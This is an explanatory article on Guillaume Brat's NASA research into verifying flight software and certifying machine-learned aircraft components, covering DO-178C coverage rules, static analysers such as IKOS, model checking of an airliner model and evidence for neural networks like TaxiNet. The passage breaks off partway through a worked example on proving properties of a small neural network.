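# Guillaume Brat on verifying autonomous and machine-learned aircraft systems

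## Brat's career and how flight software is certified

Guillaume Brat is a computer scientist at NASA Ames Research Center in California. Brat works on verification and validation (V&V) of aircraft and spacecraft software, which means checking that a system meets its requirements and that the requirements are the right ones. The earliest entry on the page *Guillaume Brat* in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, is a 1994 paper on fault tolerance in programs that run across several computers. In 1998 Brat and Vijay Garg published a way of analysing the timing of real-time systems with (max, +) algebra, an arithmetic in which taking the maximum replaces addition. By 2000 Brat was working on finding errors in programs themselves, and co-wrote *Model Checking Programs* with Willem Visser, Klaus Havelund and Seungjoon Park. The ESEC/FSE software engineering conference included that work in its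 2020 programme as an "impact paper", according to the conference profile *Guillaume P. Brat*.

Brat (2010), a paper about NASA's V&V research, lists Brat's affiliation as Carnegie Mellon University. *Reducing V&V cost of flight critical systems: myth or reality?* (2017) lists Brat as lead of Robust Software Engineering, the Ames group that builds tools for checking safety-critical software. Agogino's *AI Verification Tools*, a set of slides that NASA catalogued in 2025, still named Brat and Sandy Lozito as the group's leads. By August 2026, NASA's *Robust Software Engineering* page listed Lozito as acting lead and Brat as a member. In April 2025, Brat spoke for Ames at a NASA workshop in Washington, giving the talk *Ames Autonomous Systems Assurance* (2025). Much of the work Brat has presented is other people's, and the slides for this talk cover more than ten tools and name the researchers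 responsible for them.

### From requirements to approved software

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies complete aircraft and engines rather than software on its own, and the manufacturer proposes how to show that the software in them is acceptable. Manufacturers usually follow DO-178, a standard from the US body RTCA that is called ED-12 in Europe. Version B dates from 1992 and version C from late 2011.

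DO-178 relies on development assurance, which is confidence in a system that comes from following a prescribed, documented development process. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, point out that the statistical methods engineers use on physical devices do not apply to software, and that nobody had defined an objective test measure of software quality. Without such a measure for the finished program, regulators closely examine how the developer built and checked it.

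Engineers start from the requirements for the whole system and write high-level requirements for the software, then a design (an architecture plus low-level requirements), then source code, which a compiler turns into an executable program. Brat quotes a higher-level guidance requirement written for a model of a transport aircraft. If both flight-path-angle control and altitude control are on, flight-path-angle control must disengage and altitude control must engage once the aircraft is within 200 feet of its commanded altitude. A low-level requirement is closer to the code and might state which outputs a single function must compute from which inputs.

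At each step the developer must show that the lower layer complies with the one above, and that every part of it traces back to something in that higher layer. Moy and Ledinot (2013) describe these obligations in *Testing or Formal Verification*. Reviewers check requirements, design and code for properties such as consistency and accuracy. Testers then run the executable against both layers of software requirements, using both normal-range and abnormal inputs.

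A safety assessment of the system determines the software level, which sets how much of this a project must do. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Tests must cover the high-level requirements at levels A to D and the low-level ones at levels A to C. The process is slow and expensive, but developers know it can lead to certification. In *R and D on Complex Autonomous Systems Assurance*, Morris and Brat (2025) contrast this with AI-enabled systems, for which they find it unclear whether any path to certification exists.

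### Measuring whether the tests were enough

Tests written from requirements can miss code that no requirement mentions. DO-178C therefore also calls for structural coverage analysis, in which the developer records which parts of the code those tests exercised. If the tests did not exercise some of the code, the team has to find out why. A test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there. Writing a test from the code itself does not solve the problem, because the tester would tend to treat whatever the program does as correct.

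At level C, the tests must execute every statement. Level B adds decision coverage, which requires every decision, such as the check in an "if" statement, to come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own.

Take the decision "A or B", where A could stand for a low reading on one fuel sensor and B for a low reading on another, and a true result turns on a warning light. Three tests are enough:

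| Test | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | true |
| 2 | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | false |

Tests 1 and 3 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A affects the outcome on its own. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for B. Tests 1 and 3 alone would satisfy decision coverage, but code that ignored the second sensor would pass them. Testing with both conditions true and then both false would also satisfy decision coverage, but the wrong expression "A and B" would pass.

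For a decision with *n* inputs, MC/DC needs at least *n* + 1 tests, while trying every combination needs 2ⁿ. With 36 inputs, that is 37 tests against about 69 billion, which would take almost 22 years at a hundred tests a second. Hayhurst and colleagues report that, of about 20,000 logical expressions in five level A avionics units, some four-fifths had a single condition and two had 36 or more.

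MC/DC measures how thoroughly a program is tested, so a program can reach full coverage while correctly implementing a wrong requirement. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* describes an industry survey in which many developers found MC/DC difficult to achieve and its cost exorbitant.

### What each kind of check can establish

Testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. It can use the real executable on the real hardware and can expose faults, but it proves nothing about untested inputs.

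Static analysis means examining a program's code for errors without running it. Some analysers rest on abstract interpretation, a theory for computing a safe over-approximation of everything a program can do, so they cover all inputs at once and can prove, for instance, that no operation ever reads past the end of an array. An analysis is sound if it never misses an error of the kind it looks for, within its stated assumptions. The over-approximation has a price in false alarms, warnings about operations that are in fact safe. A clean result also leaves open whether the program does what its users need. (Brat's 2017 paper has the opposite gloss on "sound", as a guarantee against reporting errors that are not there. This looks like a slip, because Brat goes on to blame imprecision for some of the NASA analyser's own warnings.)

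Model checking systematically explores a system's possible states to prove a property or find a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps that ends in a violation. The number of states can be so large that the tool never finishes. When engineers check a model of the system, a proof applies to the system only as far as the model represents it accurately.

Runtime analysis checks a program's behaviour against stated properties while the program runs, in a test or in flight. It can reveal violations in the run it observes but cannot rule them out in other runs.

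### Credit for proofs

Under DO-178B, a company that wanted to replace tests with mathematical proof had to agree on an alternative with the authorities, as Airbus did. DO-178C came with a supplement, DO-333, that makes such evidence a standard option. It defines a formal method as a formal model, whose syntax and meaning are defined mathematically, combined with a formal analysis. The analysis may be model checking, abstract interpretation or a deductive method such as theorem proving, in which a tool uses the program's text to prove that the program meets a written specification. A developer may use formal methods for a few objectives or as the main evidence for many.

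Structural coverage makes no sense for a proof, since nothing runs. DO-333 puts four other activities in its place, which Moy and Ledinot explain:

- The developer shows that there is a proof or other verification evidence for every requirement, and justifies each assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can deliver.
- The developer shows that the requirements are complete, so that they fix an output for every input condition and the input conditions for every output.
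- The developer shows that outputs depend on inputs only in the ways the design intended.
- Reviewers look for code that matches no requirement. DO-333 does not let formal analysis do this job, because a tool with few enough false alarms to be usable would miss some of that code.

A developer who proves properties of the source code must also show that they hold for the compiled program, because that is what runs on the aircraft.

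Airbus, for example, replaced some unit testing with "unit proof" on parts of the critical software of the A400M, A380 and A350. An engineer writes down what a C function may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its outputs, then codes the function and gives the specification and the code to a theorem prover. Airbus still tests the integrated software, including its timing and its interaction with the hardware. For developers without that experience, NASA Langley commissioned worked examples from industry. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* covers the use of theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation on one flight guidance system.

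Brat welcomed DO-333 but complained that a developer can earn credit for a formal result without connecting it to any particular risk in the aircraft. Brat saw in this "the potential for misleading safety claims". To address this, Brat favours an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a given use. It presents the proof alongside its assumptions and the claim it supports, so a reviewer can question all of them together.

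### The case for checking earlier

NASA's programme on flight-critical systems grew out of plans for NextGen, the modernised US air traffic system. *An Overview of the V&V of Flight-Critical Systems Effort at NASA* (Brat, 2011) describes a growing concern that existing verification and validation (V&V) techniques would not be adequate for NextGen. Cost was part of the case for the programme from the start, and in 2010 Brat was already calling for earlier V&V and formal methods to increase safety and reduce expense.

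According to Brat's 2017 paper, a look back after five years, software and systems account for more than half the cost of developing a new airliner. V&V makes up 75% of the cost of developing software, mostly because DO-178B relies on testing and MC/DC. Developers introduce 80–90% of faults between the requirements and the code but catch 96% of faults during testing, when a repair can mean new code, a new design or even changed requirements. The paper argues that it would be more efficient to catch each error at the stage where it enters. NASA therefore built tools for the separate stages, including CoCoSim, which checks design models against requirements, and the static analyser IKOS.

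Brat wants to keep testing, but wants developers to "fly through testing" with few surprises left to find. Brat's reason for keeping it is partly psychological, in that pilots and controllers feel more comfortable with a system that has been tested. This understates the case for testing, because a proof about source code does not cover everything, and Airbus still tests timing and hardware. Brat also wants better tests, and describes a NASA tool, Margins, that uses earlier runs to learn where a system's unsafe region lies and proposes new tests around it.

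Brat's 2017 slides, *Advanced Software V&V for Civil Aviation and Autonomy*, put V&V at 40–50% of software cost, well below the paper's 75%. A chart in the same slides may explain the gap. It shows V&V at 50%, software development at 20% and non-software items at 30%. If these are shares of one total, V&V is about 71% of software cost (50 parts out of 70), and the 40–50% figure is probably a share of the whole budget, mislabeled as a share of software cost. Moy and Ledinot give a higher extreme, with projects spending up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work. V&V is therefore very likely the largest part of software cost, but its exact share is less certain, and the reference list of Brat's paper contains no study of software costs or of where faults arise.

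Even if every percentage is right, finding faults early may not save money overall. It avoids rework, but developers must still run the tests and reach MC/DC, which Brat blames for most of the cost. To reduce that cost, a developer has to use the early evidence in place of tests, as DO-333 now permits, and the early checks must cost less than they save.

The best support comes from outside NASA. In *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations*, a 2016 study for the FAA, Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues agree that most software mistakes enter during requirements analysis, that most surface late, and that the cost of correction grows dramatically with delay. They describe savings at Rockwell Collins, where engineers worked from formal models and, when requirements changed late, could rerun the verification instead of rewriting possibly thousands of tests. At Airbus, unit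 proof took less effort overall than unit testing, chiefly because it made maintenance easier. Dassault-Aviation, the business-jet maker, could not make the same comparison because its proofs supplemented an analysis that people had always done by hand, never by testing.

Heimdahl and colleagues also warn that a wrong assumption or a badly chosen abstraction can make a proof misleading, and that a company that automates its checks may miss errors its engineers used to notice in passing. They found no evidence that the industry needed to radically change how it used DO-178B.

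NASA's own tools have no such record. Brat describes what they do and reports technical results. For example, the team verified 17 of 20 guidance requirements on the transport aircraft model, and the other three concerned behaviour the model did not include. That is decent evidence that design-stage checking can work on a realistic example. On costs, Brat states only a belief that systematic use of the tools will let industry reduce them. The paper contains no before-and-after comparison, and NASA had been unable to try IKOS on commercial flight systems, so whether the tools would cut costs was still an open question.

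In 2017, NASA's tools were weakest at the earliest stage of development, when requirements are written. Heimdahl and colleagues cite the computer scientist John Rushby, who observed in 2013 that all commercial avionics software incidents reported until then came from integration problems caused by incorrect requirements for components. Brat's slides described NASA's requirements tool as "in its infancy", and he conceded that the other tools need formal requirements to be fully useful. Industry used none of the existing formal languages because engineers found them too mathematical or not expressive enough. That gap has since narrowed. In his April 2025 slides, Brat lists FRET, an open-source NASA tool that turns restricted English into formal logic. He names Lockheed and GE among its users but gives no figure for what they saved.

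## Checking conventional flight software for errors

No single method finds every kind of error in a program. In *Software Verification for Space Applications*, a set of lecture slides on autonomous spacecraft, Brat recommends static analysis for runtime errors, such as reading past the end of an array, and model checking for safety properties. *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software* (2004), by Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, provides some evidence on how to choose a method. It reports an experiment comparing static analysis, model checking and runtime analysis with ordinary testing.

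### The Martian rover experiment

The software was the Rover Executive, a prototype that carried out plans on K9, an experimental rover at NASA Ames. A plan might require the rover to start a second drive within 10 seconds of finishing the first. The program consisted of threads, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time and share data. Threads can deadlock, waiting for one another forever. They can also have a data race, in which two threads use the same variable at once, at least one of them changes it, and the result depends on timing.

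The researchers took old errors from the developer's records and put them back into the code. Ten were usable: four deadlocks, one data race and five plan errors, in which the rover carries out a plan wrongly. Four teams of two people each used one method, and had 16 hours for each of three successive versions. Three teams worked on the same 7,300 lines of Java. The static analysis team's tool, the commercial PolySpace C Verifier, could not analyze Java, so the team worked on a C version with different errors. That team's results are therefore not comparable with the others.

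The testers found the simplest deadlock but missed two harder ones and the data race. They wrote malformed plans deliberately but not systematically, and missed two errors that only such plans would trigger.

The runtime analysis team used Java PathExplorer, which records the order in which threads take locks (a lock lets only one thread at a time use some shared data). If two threads take the same two locks in opposite orders, the tool warns of a possible deadlock, even when the run finished normally. It gave no false alarms and found the data race in every version. It could not detect the most complex deadlock, which did not come from the order of locks. The team also did best on plan errors, though largely by reading printed output, as the testers did. The team had a second tool for checking runs against formal timing rules, but for small plans they found writing the rules more trouble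 than reading the output.

The model checking team used Java PathFinder, which tries the different orders in which threads can take their steps. It was the only team to find the most complex deadlock, but it found the data race only in the last version. To keep the number of states down, the team had replaced exact times with arbitrary choices. This produced a counterexample that could not happen in reality, which took the team hours to work out. The team then switched to a more realistic clock that could miss some errors. Even so, model checking did better than testing in every category of seeded error.

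PolySpace typically ran for eight hours and produced so many warnings that the static analysis team overlooked some obvious errors and reported many false ones. But sorting the warnings made the team read the code closely, and they found four logic errors that PolySpace was not designed to catch.

Brat and colleagues say that their results do not generalise. Each method had only two users, half the participants were doctoral students in formal methods, and one of the participants using model checking had helped to develop the tool. Participants also reported 18 unplanted errors, which the researchers left out of the comparison because they could not tell how many were distinct. This probably put testing and runtime analysis at a disadvantage, since they found many of these errors and model checking found two. But the developer had already caught the planted errors, which should have made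 them easier for testers to find. The experiment is reasonable evidence that specialised tools are better than testing at finding deadlocks and data races, but it is not a sound basis for ranking the methods overall.

The team then combined model checking, which generated every plan up to a certain size, with runtime monitoring, which checked that the rover executed each plan correctly. Later work on spacecraft software fits this approach. *Mars Code* (2014) describes how formal methods help find data races and deadlocks, and Chien (2022), in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, argues that more autonomous spacecraft will need formal methods, informal methods and testing.

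### How abstract interpretation works

PolySpace uses abstract interpretation, and so do the two analysers that Brat helped to build at NASA. The first part of Brat's lecture slides *Software Verification for Space Applications* gives a simple example. A program sets *n* to 0 and adds 1 while *n* is below 1,000. For each point in the program, the analyser looks for an interval that contains every value *n* could have there. It does this without running the loop.

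At the start of the loop, *n* is 0, then between 0 and 1 after one pass, then between 0 and 2 after two. To avoid following a thousand passes, the analyser extends the range to include every number from 0 upwards, a step called widening. It then uses the loop's test to tighten the range, which is called narrowing. The program enters the loop body only if *n* is below 1,000, so *n* is between 0 and 999 there and between 1 and 1,000 after the addition. When the loop ends, *n* must be exactly 1,000.

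The same reasoning reveals a real error from a science payload on the International Space Station. A loop filled a ten-element array, with positions 0 to 9, and left its counter at 10. A later statement used the counter as a position again and wrote past the end.

Intervals are not enough when safety depends on how two variables are related. Suppose an array has *n* elements, where *n* is between 1 and 100, and a loop indexes it with *i* from 0 to *n* − 1. The loop is safe, but intervals only record that *i* is between 0 and 99 and *n* is between 1 and 100. The analyser cannot rule out *i* being 50 when *n* is 10, so it raises a false alarm. If it also tracks the relation *i* ≤ *n* − 1, it can prove that *i* < *n* and no longer raises the alarm.

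One way to store such relations is a difference-bound matrix, a table of constraints of the form *x* − *y* ≤ *c*. In the example, the constraint is *i* − *n* ≤ −1. The analyser can also combine constraints:

*x* − *y* ≤ *c* and *y* − *z* ≤ *c*′ together give *x* − *z* ≤ *c* + *c*′.

Tracking relations between variables makes the analysis slower. With ten times as many variables, intervals take about ten times as much computation and difference-bound matrices about a thousand times as much. Polyhedra can express any linear relation among many variables, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of variables.

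### C Global Surveyor

NASA's interest in such tools was partly financial. Before its two Mars Exploration Rovers landed in 2004, NASA estimated that a coding error shutting one down overnight would in effect cost $4.4 million. PolySpace could analyse Mars flight software only in pieces of 20,000 to 40,000 lines. Analysing each piece took 8 to 12 hours and left about 20% of the checks unresolved. NASA's developers did not adopt PolySpace.

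Venet and Brat (2004), in *Precise and Efficient Static Array Bound Checking for Large Embedded C Programs*, describe the alternative they built, C Global Surveyor, which checked only whether memory accesses stay within bounds. They designed it for the flight software of Mars Pathfinder and later missions that reused its design. These programs contain thousands of small functions that pass one another pointers, which are variables that hold memory addresses. To check an access through a pointer, the analyser must determine which blocks of memory the pointer might point to, how large they are, and which positions the program might use. Pointers are themselves stored in arrays, so better information about positions gives better information about pointers, and vice versa. C Global Surveyor therefore refines the two together over several passes.

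In the paper's example, array A holds two pointers. One thread stores the address of variable I in A[0], another stores the address of J in A[1], and a third copies A[0] into a pointer P.

| Pass | A[0] may point to | A[1] may point to | P may point to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | I or J | I or J | I or J |
| First pass | I | J | I or J |
| Second pass | I | J | I |

The first pass uses the positions 0 and 1 to separate the two elements of A, but still works out P from the starting estimate. The second pass works out P from the first pass's results. If I and J were arrays of different sizes, the analyser could then check accesses through P against the right size.

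The tool also tracks relations between variables, which was very slow at first. One function with 20 pointers took more than 15 minutes to analyze. Venet and Brat changed the tool to keep variables in separate groups, averaging five variables each, and to merge groups only when the program related their variables. The same function then took about 10 seconds.

C Global Surveyor settled 64% of 37,044 checks on Mars Pathfinder's 140,000 lines of code after one round of analysis and 75% after two. A third round brought no improvement. On the 280,000 lines of Deep Space One, a probe that reused the Pathfinder software, it settled 79% of 72,152 checks. With four processors, the measured times total about 45 minutes for Pathfinder and just over an hour and a half for Deep Space One.

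Venet and Brat round the precision to 80%, which is about what PolySpace achieved. Their analyser improved on it by running faster and handling a whole program at once. The analysis left 15,103 checks unresolved in the Deep Space One software, so it was far from proving that the software's memory accesses were safe. A specialised analyser for Airbus software had produced only 11 false alarms on 75,000 lines, but that code ran in a single thread and used a restricted form of C.

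Brat and Venet report about 85% precision on the Pathfinder family in a follow-up paper, *Precise and Scalable Static Program Analysis of NASA Flight Software*. Analyzing the 540,000 lines of the Mars Exploration Rover software took between one and two days. Precision fell to 30% on software that controls biology experiments on the space station, and about 35% of the operations marked there as certain errors were not errors, because the tool could not handle pointers to hardware devices.

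### IKOS

Building a specialised analyser takes rare expertise. In *IKOS* (2014), Brat, Navas and colleagues tried to make this easier with an open-source library of ready-made parts, including several ways of representing values and relations. Developers can combine these parts into an analyser for a particular kind of program. The team used them to write a checker for array overruns in fewer than 600 lines of C++.

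IKOS uses a standard compiler to turn C or C++ into LLVM code, a simpler form that is the same for every type of computer. The team chose this approach because three commercial analysers had rejected the code of Paparazzi, a drone autopilot, although an ordinary compiler accepted it. IKOS then simplifies the code further, computes the possible values at each point in the program and checks every risky operation against them. It analyses a function afresh for each call to avoid mixing up the arrays that different calls use. It labels each check "safe", "error", "unreachable" or, if the analysis is inconclusive, "warning".

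Without access to commercial flight code, the team tried IKOS on NASA prototypes and on open-source and university projects. Brat gives these results for array overruns:

| Program | Checks | Safe | Errors | Warnings | Unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AeroQuad | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cornell helicopter | 76 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| DIY AutoPilot | 122 | 122 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paparazzi | 732 | 700 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
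| MNAV autopilot | 742 | 694 | 0 | 48 (6%) | 0 |
| Gen2 | 292 | 254 | 0 | 20 (7%) | 18 |
| FlightZ | 4,726 | 4,103 | 12 | 529 (11%) | 82 |

Brat's summary mentions the four programs without warnings and the two with under 7%, but leaves out FlightZ, a flight simulator that had by far the most checks. Brat also attributes some warnings to Paparazzi, which has none in the table, and explains that intervals lose the connection between a loop's condition and the position it uses, as in the *i* and *n* example. This explanation probably applies to MNAV.

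These are good results for small programs, but they are not directly comparable with C Global Surveyor's. The four programs without warnings had 1,130 checks in total, while Deep Space One had more than 72,000. AeroQuad has about 167,000 lines including header files, but needed only 200 checks.

The best evidence that IKOS is useful comes from BioSentinel, a small NASA spacecraft for biology research. According to Brat, in *IKOS*, a later tutorial, the tool found about 17 real bugs in its flight software. One was in code that stored commands in a 16-byte array, with positions 0 to 15. For the "open" command, the program set *n* to 14 and then wrote to position *n* + 2, one past the end. Across 13 applications, IKOS left 172 of 13,680 checks unresolved, and 79 of those were in a single application. To get there, the team had to write about 1,200 lines that modelled the software framework underneath.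 Another NASA project, Troupe, which has a swarm of rovers, ran IKOS automatically on every new build, except for one application that took over an hour and moved to a weekly schedule. (IKOS is the work of several people, and Arthaud's *IKOS* is a slide deck with the same title and much the same opening as Brat's.)

NASA still distributes IKOS under its own open-source licence. In early 2026, the unstable branch of the Linux distribution Debian carried version 3.5, which needs LLVM 14, released in 2022. This version uses intervals by default, and users who want fewer false alarms can switch on slower methods that track relations between variables.

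According to the manual in the Debian package, IKOS assumes that a program has a single thread and receives no interrupts, which are signals that make a processor pause its current work to handle something else. The Mars Exploration Rover software, by contrast, had more than a hundred threads. For a program like that, a "safe" result holds only if no other thread or interrupt can change the values involved. IKOS also ignores floating-point variables, which programs usually use to store numbers with fractions.

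### A neural network that passes the memory check

Gen2, a NASA prototype for controlling an F-15 fighter, contains a neural network that can learn how the aircraft handles after damage and take over from the conventional controller. IKOS left 20 of its 292 checks on Gen2 unresolved, so it did not fully prove even the program's memory accesses safe. Brat attributes this to how Gen2 stores the network, as a matrix whose size is recorded at the start of the same block of memory. To check an access, IKOS has to track some of the block's contents as well as its length.

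Even if a better analyser settled all 20, the result would not show that the network steers the aircraft correctly. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If someone replaced Gen2's weights with random numbers and kept the matrix the same size, the program would read the same positions in memory and pass the same check, but its commands to the aircraft could be disastrous. Proving properties of a network's outputs requires different methods.

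### Checking a design against its requirements

In *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System*, Brat, Bushnell and colleagues (2015) used model checking to find out whether a design meets its requirements. They applied it to the Transport Class Model, NASA Langley's simulation of a mid-size, twin-engine airliner, which is built from about 5,700 blocks in the design tool Simulink.

The model came without written requirements, so the team wrote 20 for the guidance system, starting from US aviation regulations and Boeing 737 training material. One was that the system "shall be capable of climbing at a defined rate", within the limits of the engines and airspeed. This could mean that the system must always climb when told to, even if the engines limit the rate, or that it need only obey when the requested rate is within those limits. The team chose the first meaning after talking to an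 aerospace expert.

The researchers then separated what the software does from how the aircraft responds. They set out to prove that the software increases its pitch command when the commanded flight-path angle (the angle of climb or descent) is above the actual angle, and reduces it when the commanded angle is below. They assumed that the aircraft would climb or descend accordingly. Most of the 20 requirements needed similar assumptions about physics, which experts confirmed but nobody formally proved.

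The model checker, PKind, uses *k*-induction. It shows that a property holds for the first *k* steps, and that whenever the property has held for *k* steps in a row, it also holds at the next. The property therefore holds for runs of any length. PKind proved most of the requirements it could handle directly in about two seconds each. It found no proof for six others within a five-hour limit, so the team split each of those proofs into parts.

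The general rule, as Brat explains it in the lecture slides, is that if one component has property P whenever assumption A holds, and another component guarantees A, then the two together have property P. For the climb requirement, the team proved four smaller properties:

- The flight-path control engages when the pilot selects it and is not moving the stick.
- The altitude control does not engage unless its mode is on.
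- When the altitude control is not engaged, it sends no commands.
- When the flight-path control is engaged, it moves the pitch command in the right direction.

With flight-path mode on and altitude mode off, the right controller is active and nothing interferes with it, so the climb requirement follows.

The team verified 17 of the 20 requirements, though not all with equally strong evidence. Brat notes that one rested on testing and bounded model checking, which covers only a limited number of steps. The results apply to a repaired version of the model. In the original, some components produced output while switched off, and the pilot's manual inputs did not override the autopilot on all three axes. Both faults came from missing parts, which the team added before the final proofs.

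The study took about three person-months. Running the verification took only 0.2 person-months, while collecting the requirements, making them precise and working out the physical assumptions took 1.25. Brat and colleagues had seriously underestimated the work on requirements, which they found they could not do without an aerospace expert.

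## Gathering evidence to certify a machine-learned component

The airliner study depended on experts who could explain what the guidance system was supposed to do. This is harder to explain for a machine-learned component, whose behaviour comes from training data. TaxiNet, a neural network that NASA studied with Boeing, uses pictures from an onboard camera to estimate an aircraft's position relative to the runway centreline. An engineer can require the estimate to be correct to within a metre, but nobody can write a formula that finds the centreline from the pixels of any picture, which is why people train a network to do it.

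Tracing code to requirements doesn't help much either. The code that runs a network is mostly multiplication and addition, and looks much the same whatever the network is for. As with Gen2, the behaviour depends on the weights. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, point out that a model can have millions of weights and that nobody can trace the effect of any single one on the output. To connect a weight to a requirement, a developer would have to connect the training data to that requirement.

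Structural coverage is also meaningless for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. Yet even if the inputs are only grey pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, there are 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, a number with more than 24,000 digits.

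Tests can only sample these pictures. In *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, a May 2021 talk to the standards committee SAE G-34, Brat warned that test scores can produce "large overconfidence" in a network. This can happen when the test pictures are too similar to the training pictures, or when the pictures the network receives in service differ from both.

### Connecting the evidence to risks

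Brat complains that DO-178C and DO-333 do not connect proofs to specific risks. His complaint matters even more for a neural network, because a proof may cover only some of the network's inputs. A reviewer needs to know which accident the proof helps to prevent and what protects the aircraft on inputs the proof does not cover.

Brat's remedy is an assurance case, which NASA builds with AdvoCATE, a tool developed by Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and colleagues. Users begin with a table of hazards. In an example from Brat's 2025 slides, the hazard is an encounter with a small private aircraft, which could end in a near miss or a collision. The user rates the hazard's severity and likelihood, adds controls such as a system that detects and avoids other aircraft, and rates the remaining risk.

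AdvoCATE can also show the hazard as a "bow tie" diagram. Causes are on the left, consequences are on the right, and the barriers that prevent the event or limit the damage are in between. For TaxiNet, the event might be the aircraft drifting towards the runway's edge because glare caused a wrong estimate. Tests in glare would be evidence about how likely that is, and automatic braking near the edge would be a recovery barrier. The user then writes an argument that the barriers are good enough and attaches the evidence.

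Brat explains that when the evidence is a proof, AdvoCATE also records the proof method, such as splitting the proof into parts. NASA demonstrated the approach in March 2021 on neural networks that track a centreline, and later extended AdvoCATE so that operators can update a case with flight data. The tool makes an argument easier to inspect, but people still have to judge whether the argument is right. Brat lists Boeing and the FAA among the tool's users but gives no evidence on whether it helps reviewers catch mistakes.

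### NASA's tools and Europe's first draft

EASA, the European aviation regulator, had recently drafted its first guidance on machine learning when Brat spoke to G-34. The draft covered "Level 1" systems, which give a person information or help with a decision. Its main idea was learning assurance, which extends development assurance to the data and the training. The developer has to show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network generalises, meaning it also works on inputs outside its training data.

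Brat listed the NASA work that could help with each of EASA's objectives. Most of that work applied to networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment and then stay fixed, unlike Gen2's, which can learn in flight.

| Objective in EASA's draft | NASA tool or method |
|---|---|
| Check that the requirements are valid | FRET |
| Check the data against quality requirements | Nearest-neighbour classifier, separation of video frames, SysAI |
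| Give measurable guarantees of generalisation | Test sets that differ more and more from the training data |
| Verify the trained network against its requirements | Prophecy |
| Analyse robustness | MARGInS, SysAI, Prophecy |
| Identify the operating conditions the data must cover | None listed |
| Make sure the labels are correct | None listed |
| Qualify the training software, if claiming credit for it | None listed |
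| Assess differences between training and verification hardware | None listed |

Brat also listed no tool for several objectives that mainly require good records, such as describing the learning process and the network's architecture. The nearest-neighbour classifier partly fills the gap on labels. It bases its answer on the most similar training pictures and displays them, so an engineer can spot one with the wrong label.

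### Requirements that allow for mistakes

In 2021, FRET, NASA's requirements tool, could express only what must happen always, eventually or after some event, which suits conventional code. A single bad estimate would violate a requirement that TaxiNet always be correct to within a metre, and any realistic network will produce some bad estimates. A more useful requirement would set a minimum success rate, such as 99.9% of pictures under stated conditions. Brat told G-34 that FRET needed an extension for probabilistic requirements, and FRET had one by April 2025.

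FRET can also check whether a set of requirements is realisable, which means that some system could satisfy all of them whatever its surroundings do. Suppose one requirement is to stop within five seconds if the camera fails, and another is never to stop on an active runway. No system can satisfy both if the camera fails on an active runway. Finding the conflict early could keep a team from training a network to meet requirements that conflict. The check does not show that the requirements are the right ones, or that a particular network meets them.

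### Test pictures that are too familiar

Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical. Suppose a developer randomly assigns 80% of the frames to training and 20% to testing. The chance that both neighbours of a test frame are also test frames is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so 96% of test frames are next to at least one training frame. A network could do well on this test by memorising its training frames, so the measured accuracy would be too high.

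Brat's group corrected this by dividing the video into blocks of time, using some blocks for training and others for testing, and discarding the edges of the test blocks. With a ten-minute video, for example, a developer could make twenty 30-second blocks and reserve four for testing. Cutting five seconds from both ends of each test block discards a third of the test video and leaves 80 seconds, none of it within five seconds of a training frame. Blocks from one video can still share the same runway, weather and light, so the method removes near-duplicates but doesn't show how the network would perform elsewhere.

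The same difficulty affects EASA's request for guarantees of generalisation. A simple guarantee of this kind comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If a network has a true error rate *p* and a measured error rate *p̂* on *n* test pictures, then with 95% confidence

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √(ln 40 / 2*n*).

For 10,000 pictures, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points. But the formula assumes that the test pictures are independent, which video frames are not. The margin also applies only to pictures from the same source as the test set, so the true error rate in service could be far outside it if conditions differ.

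Brat thought the assumption was reasonable for one of EASA's examples, predicting how fast aircraft climb and descend, because there is plenty of similar data from real flights. He thought it much less reasonable for finding a runway or spotting debris on one. For a network that identified a path from camera pictures, Brat's group instead made a series of test sets that were less and less like the training data and measured how quickly performance fell, to learn how much difference is safe.

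This is more realistic than a guarantee based on a doubtful assumption, but weaker, because it shows only how the network performs under the differences the researchers included. A network might work despite a change of season and still fail on a wet runway at sunset, and it is not obvious how to measure "difference" in a way that would predict such failures.

### Proving something about the network itself

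Corina Păsăreanu and Divya Gopinath of NASA's SafeDNN project are among the researchers on Prophecy, a tool for proving properties of a neural network. Prophecy produces contracts of the form σ ⇒ P, meaning that if an input satisfies the condition σ, the output satisfies P. It first infers likely contracts from the network's behaviour on examples, then tries to prove them for every input that satisfies σ, using a decision procedure (an algorithm for settling logical questions).

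The method relies on a common kind of neuron called a ReLU, which outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Each ReLU is therefore either on or off. For any fixed pattern of on and off ReLUs, the network is a linear formula, which is much easier to reason about.

Here is a toy version. A network receives the brightness of the left half of a picture, *a*, and of the right half, *b*. It has two neurons:

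*h*₁ = max(0, *a* − *b*) and *h*₂ = max(0, *b* − *a*).

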